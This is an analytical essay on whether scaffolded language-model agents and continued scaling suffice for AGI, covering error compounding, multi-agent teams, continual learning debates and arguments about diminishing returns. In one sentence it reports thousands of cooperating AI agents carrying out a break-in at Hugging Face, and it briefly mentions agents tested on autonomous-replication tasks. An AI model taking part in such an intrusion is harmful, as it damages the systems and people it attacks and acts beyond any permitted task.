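- Reflexion asks the model to consider why an attempt failed and includes its answer in the prompt for the next attempt.
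- Voyager, which plays the game Minecraft, saves working code for each action in a library, so that it can build complex actions from simple ones.
- In a simulated village by Park and colleagues, a language model rates the importance of each character's memories and periodically summarises them. The characters stayed consistent over several days and managed to organise a Valentine's Day party.

A good loop can't make up for a weak model. In 2023, Kinniment and colleagues tested four agents on tasks related to autonomous replication. The agents could generally find a password in a file system, but none could create a Bitcoin wallet. AutoGPT, a popular program from the same year, already had GPT-4 set itself sub-tasks, store them in memory and carry them out. 80,000 Hours reports that by early 2026, many software engineers felt coding agents had crossed a threshold of reliability. The basic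 loop was much the same as in 2023, which suggests that most of the change came from better models.

### Twenty steps in a row

Errors compound over an agent's actions as they do over a chain of thought. 80,000 Hours gives the example of booking a hotel, which takes tens of steps. If an agent gets each step right 90% of the time and never corrects an error, it completes 20 steps about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰). At 99% per step, it succeeds about 82% of the time. An improvement that looks small on a test of single steps can therefore make an agent useful for longer tasks.

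Correcting errors has a similar effect. Suppose the agent gets a step right with probability p and notices a fraction d of its errors. When it notices one, it undoes the step and tries again. Each step then ends either in success or in an error the agent has missed, and the chance of success is

p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − d))

The table applies this formula to an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time on the first attempt.

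| Errors noticed | Reliability per step after retries | Success over 20 steps | Success over 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 12% | 0.003% |
| Half | 94.7% | 34% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 98.9% | 80% | 33% |
| 99% | 99.9% | 98% | 89% |

An agent that notices nine in ten of its errors and retries does almost as well as one that makes a tenth as many errors, and it needs only about 1.1 attempts per step. This is the best argument for agent loops. They let developers improve error detection, which is often easier than preventing errors because failed tests and error messages reveal many faults without extra work by the model.

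The calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first and that the agent can undo its mistakes. Neither is always true. A model that has misunderstood the request will probably misunderstand it again, and an agent can't take back an email it has sent. Errors are also harder to notice in work without clear criteria for success. Agents should therefore do much better at programming than at, say, negotiating a contract, even if their first attempts at both are equally good.

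### Unhobbling and the compute-equivalent gain

Leopold Aschenbrenner uses the word "unhobbling" for removing obstacles that keep a trained model from using abilities it already has. A model that must answer at once, with no notes, calculator or second attempt, will do worse than it could. Letting it take notes, use tools and try again makes it more capable without a new kind of network. If the idea is right, forecasts based only on training compute will be too low.

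Davidson and colleagues proposed the compute-equivalent gain to compare such improvements with scaling. Suppose an enhancement raises the score of a compute-optimal model trained with compute C. If a model without the enhancement would need training compute C′ to reach that higher score, the gain is C′/C. A gain of 5 means that the enhancement raises the score on that test as much as using five times the training compute would.

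They worked from published results and ran no experiments. Many of their estimates are lower bounds, because they could only observe that a small enhanced model beat a larger model without the enhancement. The table gives one or two examples of each kind of enhancement they studied. They use "scaffolding" only for programs that structure a model's reasoning, and count retrieval as a tool.

| Kind | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
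|---|---|---|---|
| Tools | Toolformer | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and time; none on translation | Unchanged |
| Tools | RETRO | 43 on Wikipedia text; almost none on two datasets | Up to 1.1 times |
| Prompting | Chain of thought | About 9 on several benchmarks | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that searches a tree of possible actions | Over 10 on short programming problems | About 80 times |
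| Choosing among solutions | A verifier that rates 100 attempts | Over 26 on mathematical word problems | 200 times |
| Better fine-tuning data | Carefully cleaned scientific text | About 5 in science; over 67 in mathematics | Unchanged |

Most of the enhancements examined have a gain above 5, and the extra training typically takes less than 1% of the pretraining compute. On Aschenbrenner's estimate that training compute grows by half an order of magnitude a year, a gain of 10 equals two years of growth. With the LATS scaffold, the older GPT-3.5 beat GPT-4 with ordinary prompting.

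But a gain of 10 on programming problems doesn't make a model as good overall as ten times the compute would, because more pretraining improves nearly everything, while a calculator only helps with arithmetic. The estimates can also be unreliable. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of about 400 for LATS on a question-answering benchmark, but they had only two data points for the underlying trend and call the figure very uncertain. They don't know how the gains change as models grow. They also don't know how much enhancements add when developers combine them, so it would be a mistake to multiply the figures in the table.

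The measure also fails where scaffolding matters most, because C′ has no sensible value when a bare model can't do the task at all. In 2023, Boiko and colleagues connected GPT-4 to laboratory equipment, creating an agent that could search for a procedure, write instructions for a robot and synthesise several substances. No amount of extra pretraining would have let a model without the equipment do that.

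The unhobbling argument has a similar difficulty, because before an enhancement works, nobody can tell whether a failure comes from an obstacle or a missing ability. Afterward, it is easy to say that the model had the ability all along. Many past failures did come from obstacles, which is useful evidence for the sufficiency claim, but it doesn't follow that the remaining ones do.

### Teams of agents

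Developers can run several agents instead of giving one agent a better loop. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* distinguishes several arrangements already in use. Grok 4 Heavy and o3-pro run many copies of a model on the same problem. Claude Research splits a question among agents that work separately. In Claude Code, agents may edit the same files and interfere with each other's work. Epoch AI believes that most economically relevant tasks can be split among agents, especially since the agents can share information while they work.

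*Position* also makes a theoretical case for specialised agents. It treats the world's tasks as K separate surfaces in a space of D dimensions, each with at most d dimensions. A single model trained on N examples has an error of about N^(−1/D). If a router sends every task to the right specialist, the combined error is about K × N^(−1/d), which shrinks much faster as N grows when d is far below D.

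The result depends on assuming that the router makes almost no mistakes and that the specialists can exploit the low-dimensional surfaces while the single model has to learn the whole space. In Sharma and Kaplan's theory, one network can exploit such surfaces too, which would remove most of the advantage. Even under the paper's assumptions, the specialists may need a great deal of data to pull ahead. With ten tasks of 10 dimensions each in a 50-dimensional space, they do so only after about 3 trillion examples, if the constants that the formula leaves out are equal.

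Kim and colleagues tested the question directly by running nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six benchmarks, with each model working alone and in four kinds of team. The most capable models were GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In an independent team, the agents never communicate and the software joins their outputs. A centralised team has a coordinator that assigns and checks work, the members of a decentralised team discuss the problem with each other, and a hybrid team combines the two. They kept the prompts, tools and total computing budget the same, so a single agent could take more steps than any one member of a team.

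| Benchmark | Task | Best team, relative to one agent | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance-Agent | Work of an entry-level financial analyst | +81% | +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information across websites | +9% | −35% |
| WorkBench | Common business activities | +6% | −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line computer tasks | +2% | −19% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing real software | −2% | −15% |
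| PlanCraft | Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

With the same model, changing the scaffold raised the average success rate on the finance tasks from 35% to 63%, but lowered it on the planning tasks from 57% to as little as 17%. The finance tasks are easy to split between agents, because one can read regulatory filings while another looks at the news. Crafting an item in Minecraft is harder to split. A single agent looked up the recipe, moved the materials and crafted the item in three turns. A centralised team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check an inventory that all the agents could already see, and used up its budget on messages.

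Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less room to improve and coordination still added overhead. WorkBench is a mild exception, since a single agent succeeded 63% of the time and decentralised teams still did slightly better. Kim and colleagues report that independent teams amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised teams only 4.4 times. These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, while the share of tasks that failed rose by a factor of only about 1.1 to 1.3.

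The experiment is good evidence that adding agents doesn't automatically help, but it is a weaker guide to any particular case. The fitted formula explains only 37% of the variation in results, although it correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases set aside for testing. Two of the benchmarks used only 20 tasks for each combination of model and team. The researchers also fixed the total budget, so they didn't test the main reason developers run large teams, which is to spend more computation on a problem than one agent can use.

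NTT Research's *Can Adding More AI Agents Reduce Performance?* describes a test with 4 to 128 agents. Performance on one synthetic task peaked at 16 agents and then fell. The peak depends on the task, the model and how the agents communicate, so 16 is not a general limit.

### Ten thousand agents and a million

In September 2026, OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. It is one of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million award (Chivers, 2026, *OpenAI agents find proof to $1 million Millennium Prize Problem*). According to TechSpot's *OpenAI claims 10,000 of its AI agents solved one of mathematics' hardest* (2026), 10,000 agents worked for 88 hours, a combined running time of about 100 years.

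Running many agents helps most when each has a small chance of success and a checker can recognise the right answer. If each agent has a 1 in 10,000 chance and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 10,000 agents succeeds is 63%. Adding agents helps little if they all share the same blind spot. The Navier–Stokes proof shows that a swarm can produce a major result, but separating the swarm's contribution from the model's would require a comparison with fewer agents given the same total computation.

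In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam (2026) thinks it is easy to overrate the benefit of adding more agents. He distinguishes speed from intelligence, arguing that more agents can solve many problems faster but that the gains on harder problems shrink very quickly and may stop altogether. He concludes that even millions or billions of copies of today's models are unlikely to make repeated breakthroughs on the hardest problems unless agents get much better at dividing up the work. He acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like and that the returns may change.

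Naam also reports from an earlier post that token use per researcher at OpenAI had risen 124-fold, while the number of experiments each researcher ran had risen only 1.6-fold. AI experiments need chips, and generating more text doesn't give a lab more chips, so the gap is not a clean measure of how well agents work in parallel.

The economics blogger Noah Smith, who published the post, questions in his introduction how much the argument matters while the underlying models keep improving so steadily. His point is fair for the sufficiency claim, because Naam is writing about superintelligence. AGI requires only that some arrangement of models can do what a capable person can do, even if a million agents aren't much cleverer than one.

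Others expect more from groups of agents. In *Artificial symbiotic intelligence*, Bratton, Agüera y Arcas and Manyika (2026) suggest that AGI may arrive as a society of agents with abilities beyond those of any one model. Genewein and colleagues describe collectives as one of four possible routes from AGI to superintelligence. In November 2026, a month after Naam's post, Patel (2026) forecast in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI systems would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. He bases this partly on their rapid progress in fields where software can check the answer. His forecast conflicts with Naam's about the pace of automated research, but the models could still improve as he expects if Naam is right about swarms.

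### From scaffold to training

Developers tend to train the next model to do what the last one needed a scaffold for. Chain of thought began as a prompting technique, and models now learn it through reinforcement learning. 80,000 Hours describes the same process for agents, in which developers set an agent a task, reinforce what it did if it succeeds, and add the successful attempts to the next generation's training data. More recently, developers have trained models to cooperate, which helped thousands of agents work together in the break-in at the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026.

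The measured benefit of a particular scaffold often shrinks as base models improve. Davidson and colleagues found smaller gains from chain-of-thought prompting when they repeated their estimates with newer models. Kim and colleagues cite a similar finding by Gao and colleagues for teams of agents. Kim and colleagues also expect that models may eventually solve in a single response some tasks that now need a loop, such as repairing software.

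Forecasters who treat scaffolding as a separate source of progress risk counting it twice. If a hand-built planning program improves today's model as much as ten times the compute would, and the next model plans well without it, the program will add little to that model because the model's better score already includes the gain.

Training can't replace all scaffolding. A network can learn when to search and how to read the results, but it still needs search to find documents written after its training ended. Even if it learns to write better programs, an interpreter will run them more reliably than the network would. The scaffolding that lasts is likely to be fairly simple, with a loop, a place to store notes and access to ordinary software.

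On balance, absorption helps the sufficiency claim. A system that needed engineers to write a new scaffold for every job would hardly be general. Each time training replaces a scaffold, it shows that the existing kind of network can learn to do something that seemed to require an extra component. This also fits Sutton's argument in "The Bitter Lesson" that learning eventually beats methods built by hand.

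This process has two limits. It relies on reinforcement learning, so it works best where success is easy to check, and other tasks may still need hand-built scaffolds. It also happens only when the developer next trains the model, so an agent that spends six months in a job can keep notes, but its parameters won't change in that time.

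## The case that scaling works but an ability is missing

Some critics expect scaling to keep working but deny that current architectures, even with scaffolding, can reach AGI. They disagree about what these systems lack. The main candidates are learning on the job, learning from experience instead of imitation, learning from few examples, and a model of the physical world.

### Learning on the job

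Patel (2025), a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, came to this view after spending more than 100 hours building tools for his business. He wanted language models to tidy transcripts, choose clips and help write essays. These are short tasks with text as input and output, so they should suit the models well, but he rated the results 5 out of 10. He was more bothered that the models didn't improve. His human editors get better over months because they notice small things and think about what the audience likes. A model can pick up his preferences during a session, but it loses them when the session ends.

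He compares this to teaching the saxophone by giving each student one attempt, then sending her away and writing notes for the next student. However good the notes become, no beginner will read them and play like Charlie Parker. Patel thinks prompts and summaries of past sessions fail for the same reason. Even in programming, he found that the coding agent Claude Code would undo a hard-won optimisation after condensing the session, because the summary left out why he had wanted it.

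Patel (2025) added in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that most jobs depend on skills specific to one workplace. A biologist had told him that part of her work was deciding whether a dot on a slide was a macrophage, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that image classification is a textbook problem and developers could easily train a model to do it. But the next laboratory prepares its slides differently and has its own small tasks. Patel argues that people are valuable because nobody has to build a training pipeline for each task they do.

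Patel's evidence comes mostly from his own work with the models of 2025, and poor results can have causes other than an inability to learn. In a comment on the first essay, the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote that simple fine-tuning with a little RL would probably solve Patel's podcasting problems. He thought other problems, such as being confused or bad at acting as agents, limited models on most useful tasks. He also saw the gap between how people and models learn as one of degree. People learn on the job mainly by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting, which resembles an RL update. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each attempt, but both weaknesses are shrinking.

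### Experience instead of imitation

Richard Sutton, whose essay "The Bitter Lesson" many people cite in favour of scaling, objects to starting from language models. He told Patel, in *Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*, that a language model learns what a person would say in a situation, not what will happen if it acts. In RL, the right action is the one that brings reward, so an agent can check its beliefs against the results. Sutton sees no such standard in text prediction, so he argues that what the model learns can't even serve as a first guess for experience to correct.

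He also cites the "big world hypothesis", the idea that the world is too large for anyone to teach an agent everything in advance. A new employee becomes useful by learning about particular clients and colleagues, and an agent would have to keep learning in the same way for as long as it operates.

Genewein and colleagues mention a technical problem that supports part of Sutton's case. Records of other people's decisions may not contain enough information to learn how to make them. Suppose doctors prescribe an antibiotic when a test is positive, but the records leave out the test. A model that imitates the records and prescribes the drug may then treat its own choice as evidence that the patient tested positive. Genewein and colleagues list this among the faults that might require major changes, but they say all of these faults have eased to some degree in newer models.

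Patel suggested to Sutton that pretraining could supply good first guesses and RL could then supply the experience. Sutton answered that starting from human knowledge doesn't have to be harmful, but in practice it has always turned out badly. He speculated that this is because researchers become attached to the human-knowledge approach. He doesn't count success in mathematics as a counterexample, because finding a proof is a matter of computation, whereas an agent has to discover how the world responds to its actions.

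Sutton's argument is strong against pretraining alone but weaker against the whole recipe, because RL gives a model a goal and results to check itself against. The part of his argument that still applies is that this learning stops when the developer releases the model, which is close to Patel's position. Sutton has since cofounded Oak Lab to build agents that never stop learning. According to Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he considers language models roughly a quarter of intelligence. He also says that catastrophic forgetting, in which new training wipes out old skills, is "totally curable".

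### Learning from few examples

François Chollet, who created the ARC reasoning puzzles, proposed in 2019 that intelligence is the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. By that definition, a high score after enormous practice is poor evidence of intelligence. Ilya Sutskever, a former chief scientist of OpenAI and cofounder of Safe Superintelligence, has a similar concern. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

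Sutskever describes two students of competitive programming, one who practises for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, and another who practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and he thinks models resemble the first. This could explain why a model can excel on hard tests yet alternate between two bugs, introducing the second when asked to fix the first and restoring the first when asked to fix the second. He suspects developers make the problem worse by choosing RL tasks that resemble the tests.

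Someone who hears or reads 30,000 words a day takes in about 220 million words in 20 years. Chinchilla was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or about a trillion words, which is nearly 5,000 times as many. Scaling by the 2022 formula widens this gap, because the training data should grow along with the model.

Sutskever thinks people probably have a better learning method than current AI models, because they learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably, and both are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. He accepts that people owe most of their ability in vision and movement to evolution, since these mattered to our ancestors for millions of years. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours partly because even a five-year-old recognises cars well. Part of the better method may be a person's dependable sense of how well they are doing, which lets a learner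 driver correct a mistake without waiting for a teacher to point it out or for a crash.

This conclusion doesn't quite follow. Evolution may have given people general abilities, such as language and spatial reasoning, that mathematics reuses. The student with 100 hours of practice has also had about two decades of other learning, so the fair comparison is with how quickly a pretrained model learns an unfamiliar skill.

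Inefficient learning may also matter less for a model than for a person. A company can train a model once and run millions of copies, so it can justify giving it far more practice than any person gets. Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime of thinking takes perhaps 3 × 10²³ FLOP and expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon, which is more than 3,000 lifetimes. He believes developers will reach very high performance this way before their models learn as efficiently as the best human learners. But extra compute helps least where data is scarce, such as on how one laboratory prepares its slides.

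Sutskever's position is compatible with the continuation claim. In the interview, he said current methods would "go some distance and then peter out", but The Decoder (2025) reports that he later clarified that scaling will keep bringing improvements, though "something important" will still be missing. He expects a system that learns as well as a person in 5 to 20 years.

### Models of the physical world

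Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that text leaves out most of what people and animals know about how the world behaves. He thinks a machine needs to learn from video and other sensory data to predict the consequences of its actions.

Robotics offers some support. Patel points out that people need very little training to do useful work with existing robots by remote control, so he doesn't think hardware is the main obstacle. Yet developers have to collect data from a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes or fold laundry.

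Genewein and colleagues discuss a related worry, which they call the abstraction barrier. They imagine training a modern model on as much text as today, but with only the science known before Newton. They think the model would be very unlikely to arrive at general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If so, current models may be able to recombine human concepts but not discover new ones in raw data. This is a thought experiment, and no individual human could have got from pre-Newtonian science to general relativity alone either. Genewein and colleagues raise the barrier as an obstacle to superintelligence, which has to surpass whole fields of experts.

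Of the four abilities that might be missing, a model of the physical world matters least to the sufficiency claim, because AGI as defined here covers cognitive work and not manual labour. It would matter more if poor physical understanding also held models back in engineering or in designing experiments.

### Amodei's reply

Dario Amodei told Patel, in *We are near the end of the exponential*, that models train on trillions of tokens while people never see trillions of words. He called this a genuine puzzle that probably doesn't matter. A language model starts with random parameters, whereas the human brain starts with a great deal of structure from evolution. He therefore places pretraining and RL somewhere between evolution and the learning a person does in a lifetime. He places learning from the text in the model's context between a person's long-term and short-term learning. On this account,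 comparing a model's training data with one person's reading is misleading, because some of that data gives the model structure that people get from evolution.

He then argues that models may not need to learn on the job as people do. They start with much broader knowledge than any employee, and they can adapt to whatever they read. A context of a million tokens holds what would take a person days or weeks to read. A model can just read a large codebase that a programmer might take six months to learn. Anthropic's engineers, he says, seldom complain that the model hasn't spent a year at the company. He isn't sure, but he thinks that broad training and learning in context "may just be enough" for a "country of geniuses in a data center", and that they will get at least most of the way there.

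Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and in February 2026 Amodei thought there was a good chance of solving it within a year or two. One approach is to lengthen the context, which he describes as an engineering problem. Developers would have to train models on longer texts and find enough chip memory to run them. When Patel asked about an AI video editor as good as a human with six months in the job, Amodei guessed it was one to three years away.

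Patel objected that programming is unusual because the codebase already serves as a written memory, which few other jobs have. He also thought context lengths had not grown much since 2023, after rising from 2,000 to 128,000 tokens between 2020 and 2023, and said users report that models get worse when the context is very long. Amodei replied that models can get worse in this way when developers train them on short contexts and then offer longer ones.

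Six months of full-time work is about 1,040 hours. Someone reading 250 words a minute for that long would read nearly 16 million words, or about 21 million tokens, and video would add far more. A million-token context would have to grow at least twentyfold to hold everything. An agent could keep only what matters, since most of what a worker sees isn't worth remembering, but it would have to select the right things, which Patel's coding agent failed to do.

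### Why laboratories build training environments

Patel asked why, if models can learn a job from context, AI companies pay for so many RL environments that teach models to use a web browser, Excel or Slack. His December essay argues that teaching these skills in advance is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not close if they won't.

Amodei answered that RL is following the same path as pretraining. GPT-1 trained on a narrow collection of fiction and generalised poorly. GPT-2 trained on a broad sample of the web and could do tasks it had never seen, such as continuing a list of house sizes and prices with a rough linear regression. Developers are now broadening RL from mathematics contests to programming and many other tasks. He said they want the model to generalise and are not trying to train it on every skill.

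Patel considers two other answers in the essay. The first is that RL only has to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then figure out how to build a better learner. He finds it implausible that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem people have failed to solve for decades, and he notes that such a researcher wouldn't need to be taught PowerPoint. The second is that teaching a skill once is more efficient than having every copy learn it for every customer. He accepts this for browsers and other common tools, but not for the many skills that differ between companies.

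The spending is good evidence that today's models don't learn well enough from context alone. It is weaker evidence about models in the next few years, because a company would build the environments whether it expected broad generalisation or just wanted a better product. Patel's dilemma also leaves out the middle case where training on common skills makes a model better at learning uncommon ones.

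A better test is whether RL on one set of tasks improves performance on unrelated work, so that each new skill needs less training than the last. Amodei says models already generalise substantially from tasks with checkable answers to tasks without them, but he gave no measurements in that exchange.

### Would continual learning refute the claim?

Genewein and colleagues report a consensus that today's recipe is not enough for AGI, a view compatible with much of what Amodei says. The missing ingredients they list include working memory, continual learning, nearly unlimited context, and sound decisions in interactive settings. They count all of these as evolutions, not paradigm shifts. They think adding components to the current paradigm may well lead to AGI, but they don't rule out that some faults will require replacing it.

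Whether continual learning would count against the sufficiency claim depends on how developers achieve it.

| Route to continual learning | What changes | Consistent with the sufficiency claim? |
|---|---|---|
| Longer contexts, notes and retrieval | What the model reads | Yes |
| Weekly or daily training on the agent's own work | How often developers train | Yes, if gradual changes count |
| A replacement for attention that handles unlimited text | The architecture | Disputed |
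| A new way of learning, with no separate training phase | The whole method | No |

Someone who helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, described the second route in a comment on Patel's first essay. Developers would add a round of training every week, and eventually every day, using more and more data from real work. The network and the training procedure would stay the same, so it would be odd to call this a new kind of system.

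The third row shows how broadly "evolution" can be defined. Genewein and colleagues discuss designs such as Mamba, which do without standard attention, as part of the current paradigm's evolution, although attention is the transformer's distinctive feature. They treat robust internal world models as a research direction within the paradigm, but give explicit representations of world models as an example of a possible paradigm shift.

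Critics can also change their standards. Patel writes that if he had seen Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain that it could automate half of all knowledge work. He defends changing his standard because he has learned, as each problem was solved, that jobs involve more than he had realised. By 2030 he expects significant progress on continual learning, but he also expects to find that something else is missing. He may be right, but if critics can always add another missing ability, their view is as hard to refute as the view that every invention is an evolution.

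### How long a new paradigm would take

In *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, May 2026), Scott Alexander argues that even a paradigm shift might not delay AGI much. He asks how far back in the history of AI a new approach would have to branch off. He writes that LeCun thinks the first AGIs may still use deep learning but won't be language models, and that the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus expects a combination of deep learning and something else. Alexander dates deep learning to 2010 and the transformer to 2017.

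He then applies Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something which has lasted T years will probably last about T more. In its usual form, the chance of waiting more than another t years is T/(T + t). Nine years after the transformer, this gives a 50% chance of an equally important advance within nine years and a 25% chance within three. For an advance as large as deep learning, it gives a 50% chance within 16 years and a 25% chance within about five. Alexander notes that people who think language models are enough expect AGI in about the same three to five years.

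The same formula gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 27 years for an advance comparable to the transformer, and more than 48 years for one comparable to deep learning. Alexander considers the rule an upper limit on the wait because the number of researchers has grown so fast and AI systems will soon contribute. That is a reasonable but separate argument, which the formula doesn't support.

The calculation also rests on one interval in each case and on his choice of milestones. His list has nothing between the multi-layer perceptron of 1967 and deep learning in 2010. In 1975, the rule would have given even odds of a comparable advance by 1983 and a 19% chance that none would come before 2010. The next great advance may not supply the missing ability. If AGI needs two independent advances and each has a 25% chance of arriving within three years, the chance of both arriving in that time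 is about 6%.

Alexander responds more persuasively to the objection that a new method would need years to mature. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time scaling up, and the computing power now exists. Sutskever's history of the field supports him. AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, ran on two graphics processors, and no experiment in the transformer paper used more than 64, so researchers can test a new idea with a small fraction of the computing power companies now own. Patel expects slower progress because he doubts that one discovery will solve continual learning. He thinks an early version will appear first and that reaching the human level may take another 5 to 10 years.

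### What researchers believe

In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) published a survey of 475 people, most of them academics. About three quarters thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. This fits the consensus that Genewein and colleagues describe, but the wording leaves open what counts as a current approach. A respondent who thought only of larger pretraining runs could answer "unlikely" and still believe that current architectures with scaffolding can reach AGI. The survey also came before the coding agents and mathematical proofs of 2026, which may have changed some respondents' minds.

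Some prominent sceptics have already revised part of their view. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, told Patel in October 2025 that AGI was still a decade away and that the remaining problems were solvable but difficult. Within months he began to rely on coding agents, which he had previously found disappointing. But programming gives an agent quick feedback and a written record of earlier work, so success there is weak evidence that agents can do jobs in which they would have to build up that knowledge themselves.

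## The case that scaling is running out

Other critics argue that scaling will stop before anyone reaches AGI, regardless of what current architectures could learn in principle. Constantin (2026) writes in *Stanford AI100 report* that AI100, Stanford University's hundred-year study of AI, concluded in 2026 that scaling is hitting limits.

Critics often switch between two claims that need different evidence. One is that the scaling law itself will fail, and the other is that it will hold but developers will run short of text, chips, electricity or money.

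### Arguments from diminishing returns

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made an early version of the case in their 2024 newsletter post "AI scaling myths." They saw "virtually no chance" that scaling alone would lead to AGI. Scaling laws predict how well a model guesses the next word, they wrote, but not which new abilities will follow. They also thought companies had already used all the readily available text. YouTube has 150 billion minutes of video, but most of it contains little usable speech, so they estimated that transcripts would yield far less than the 15 trillion tokens Meta had used for its Llama 3 models.

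Narayanan and Kapoor warned that a trend line doesn't show when the trend is about to end. Processor clock speeds stopped rising in the 2000s and aircraft speeds in the 1970s, largely because manufacturers decided that more speed wasn't worth the cost. They thought model scaling might have a couple of orders of magnitude left or might already be over.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus said in 2022 that deep learning was "hitting a wall". Three years later, in *The most underreported and important story in AI right now*, Marcus (2025) declared that pure scaling had failed. One of his main examples was Grok 3, which took 15 times as much compute as Grok 2 and still got basic facts wrong, such as describing an earthquake in Montana that never happened. He expected test-time compute to help in mathematics and programming, where developers can generate checked data in bulk, but not in open-ended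 work. He also predicted a major market correction, "possibly soon".

Sara Hooker, a cofounder of the AI company Adaption, argues in her 2025 essay *On the Slow Death of Scaling* that small models now routinely beat much larger ones. For example, Llama-3 8B outperforms Falcon 180B with less than a twentieth of the parameters. Dubach reports in *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* that Hooker found the same pattern across two years of submissions to a public leaderboard. Hooker's company works on cheaper ways to adapt models, so she has a commercial interest in the answer, as do the companies that sell large models.

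Her examples are better evidence against large parameter counts than against large amounts of compute. Meta trained Llama-3 8B on 15 trillion tokens, which takes about 7 × 10²³ FLOP at six FLOP per parameter per token. That is more compute than Chinchilla took, even though Chinchilla has nearly nine times as many parameters.

Toby Ord accepts the published laws and argues that they describe terrible returns. In Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025), he starts from the compute law of 2020, in which loss falls as C^(−0.05). If accuracy, a, is one divided by the loss, then

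C ∝ a²⁰

Doubling the accuracy therefore takes 2²⁰ (about a million) times as much compute. Ord points out that computer scientists rarely call a method tractable if the compute it needs grows this steeply. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed by a factor of about three each year, but they don't change the exponent.

The figure of a million depends on treating all of the loss as removable. In the 2022 formula, a hundredfold increase in compute halves the part above the irreducible loss, so the compute required still grows steeply, with roughly the 6.6th power of the improvement instead of the 20th. Any curve that approaches a floor has to bend away from a straight line, but Ord takes the bend in the 2022 curve as a sign of even worse scaling.

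Ord sums up the scaling laws as proof of "poor but predictable scaling", but he doesn't conclude that scaling is a bad investment. A small gain in accuracy may be worth a lot of money, and if each model earns enough to pay for the next, companies can continue until they hit a limit other than money.

In *Scaling 'Diminishing Returns'*, Gwern replies to this kind of argument by saying that returns have always diminished, so the complaint is only news if models do worse than the known power laws predict. *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns* (Shukla, 2025) doesn't show this. Shukla fitted an S-shaped curve to scores on MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, and found that each tenfold increase in compute would eventually add only a percentage point or two. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the curve had to flatten however capable the models became. Shukla also treats a score of 90% as a stand-in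 for AGI, and his curve reaches it at about 10²⁵ FLOP, which is less than GPT-4 probably used.

### How the predictions turned out

Marcus was right that longer thinking would help most in mathematics and programming, but he badly underestimated how much. 80,000 Hours reports that in October 2026 AI solved hundreds of the most important problems in mathematics, many of which had been open for decades. AI has also improved at less tidy work. In January 2026 the hedge fund manager Ken Griffin said that AI reports were garbage after the first few sentences. By May he said that agents did in hours or days what had taken people with doctorates in finance weeks or months. Marcus's complaint about reliability has held up better, since 80,000 Hours still lists unreliability as a reason AI has not replaced more jobs.

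The market correction had not arrived by November 2026, when Marcus (2026) wrote in *The great Generative AI unraveling* that things were "starting to fall apart". In Antithesis' *Gary Marcus in conversation with Will Wilson* (2026), he also says that AI companies have quietly adopted the symbolic methods he has long recommended, for instance in Claude Code. If he is right, that counts against pure scaling but not against the sufficiency claim, which has always allowed for code interpreters and other scaffolding.

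Narayanan and Kapoor thought that larger models no longer made business sense, because cost and other obstacles, rather than capability, were holding back adoption. Spending on frontier AI has since more than tripled each year as models improved, which suggests that limited capability was still a large part of what held adoption back. Anthropic's Mythos, which probably came from a much larger pretraining run, is also evidence against their view. They had read the cautious tone of AI executives in 2024 as a possible sign of a slowdown, but within months Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was saying that his company knew how to build AGI. They were more accurate about self-generated training data, which they expected to work in domains such as programming but not everywhere. They soon became more cautious, writing in *Is AI progress slowing down?* that it was premature to declare model scaling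 dead.

Hooker has made the most specific forecast. In a talk, AI Engineer's *Gradient-Free Continual Learning* (2026), she predicted that leading companies will not make their pretrained models another four times larger under the current architecture. She accepts that the best models are still large and that a new architecture could raise the limit. Her forecast remains open and may be hard to settle because the companies no longer publish their models' sizes.

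### How large a training run could get

The most detailed study of the physical limits is Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, from 2024. It estimates how large a single training run could be by 2030, assuming the run lasts two to nine months and one company can get only part of the available chips and power.

| Limit | What might be available | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
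| Power across several sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20 to 400 million chips equal to Nvidia's H100 | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20,000 trillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Latency | The minimum time for each training step | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

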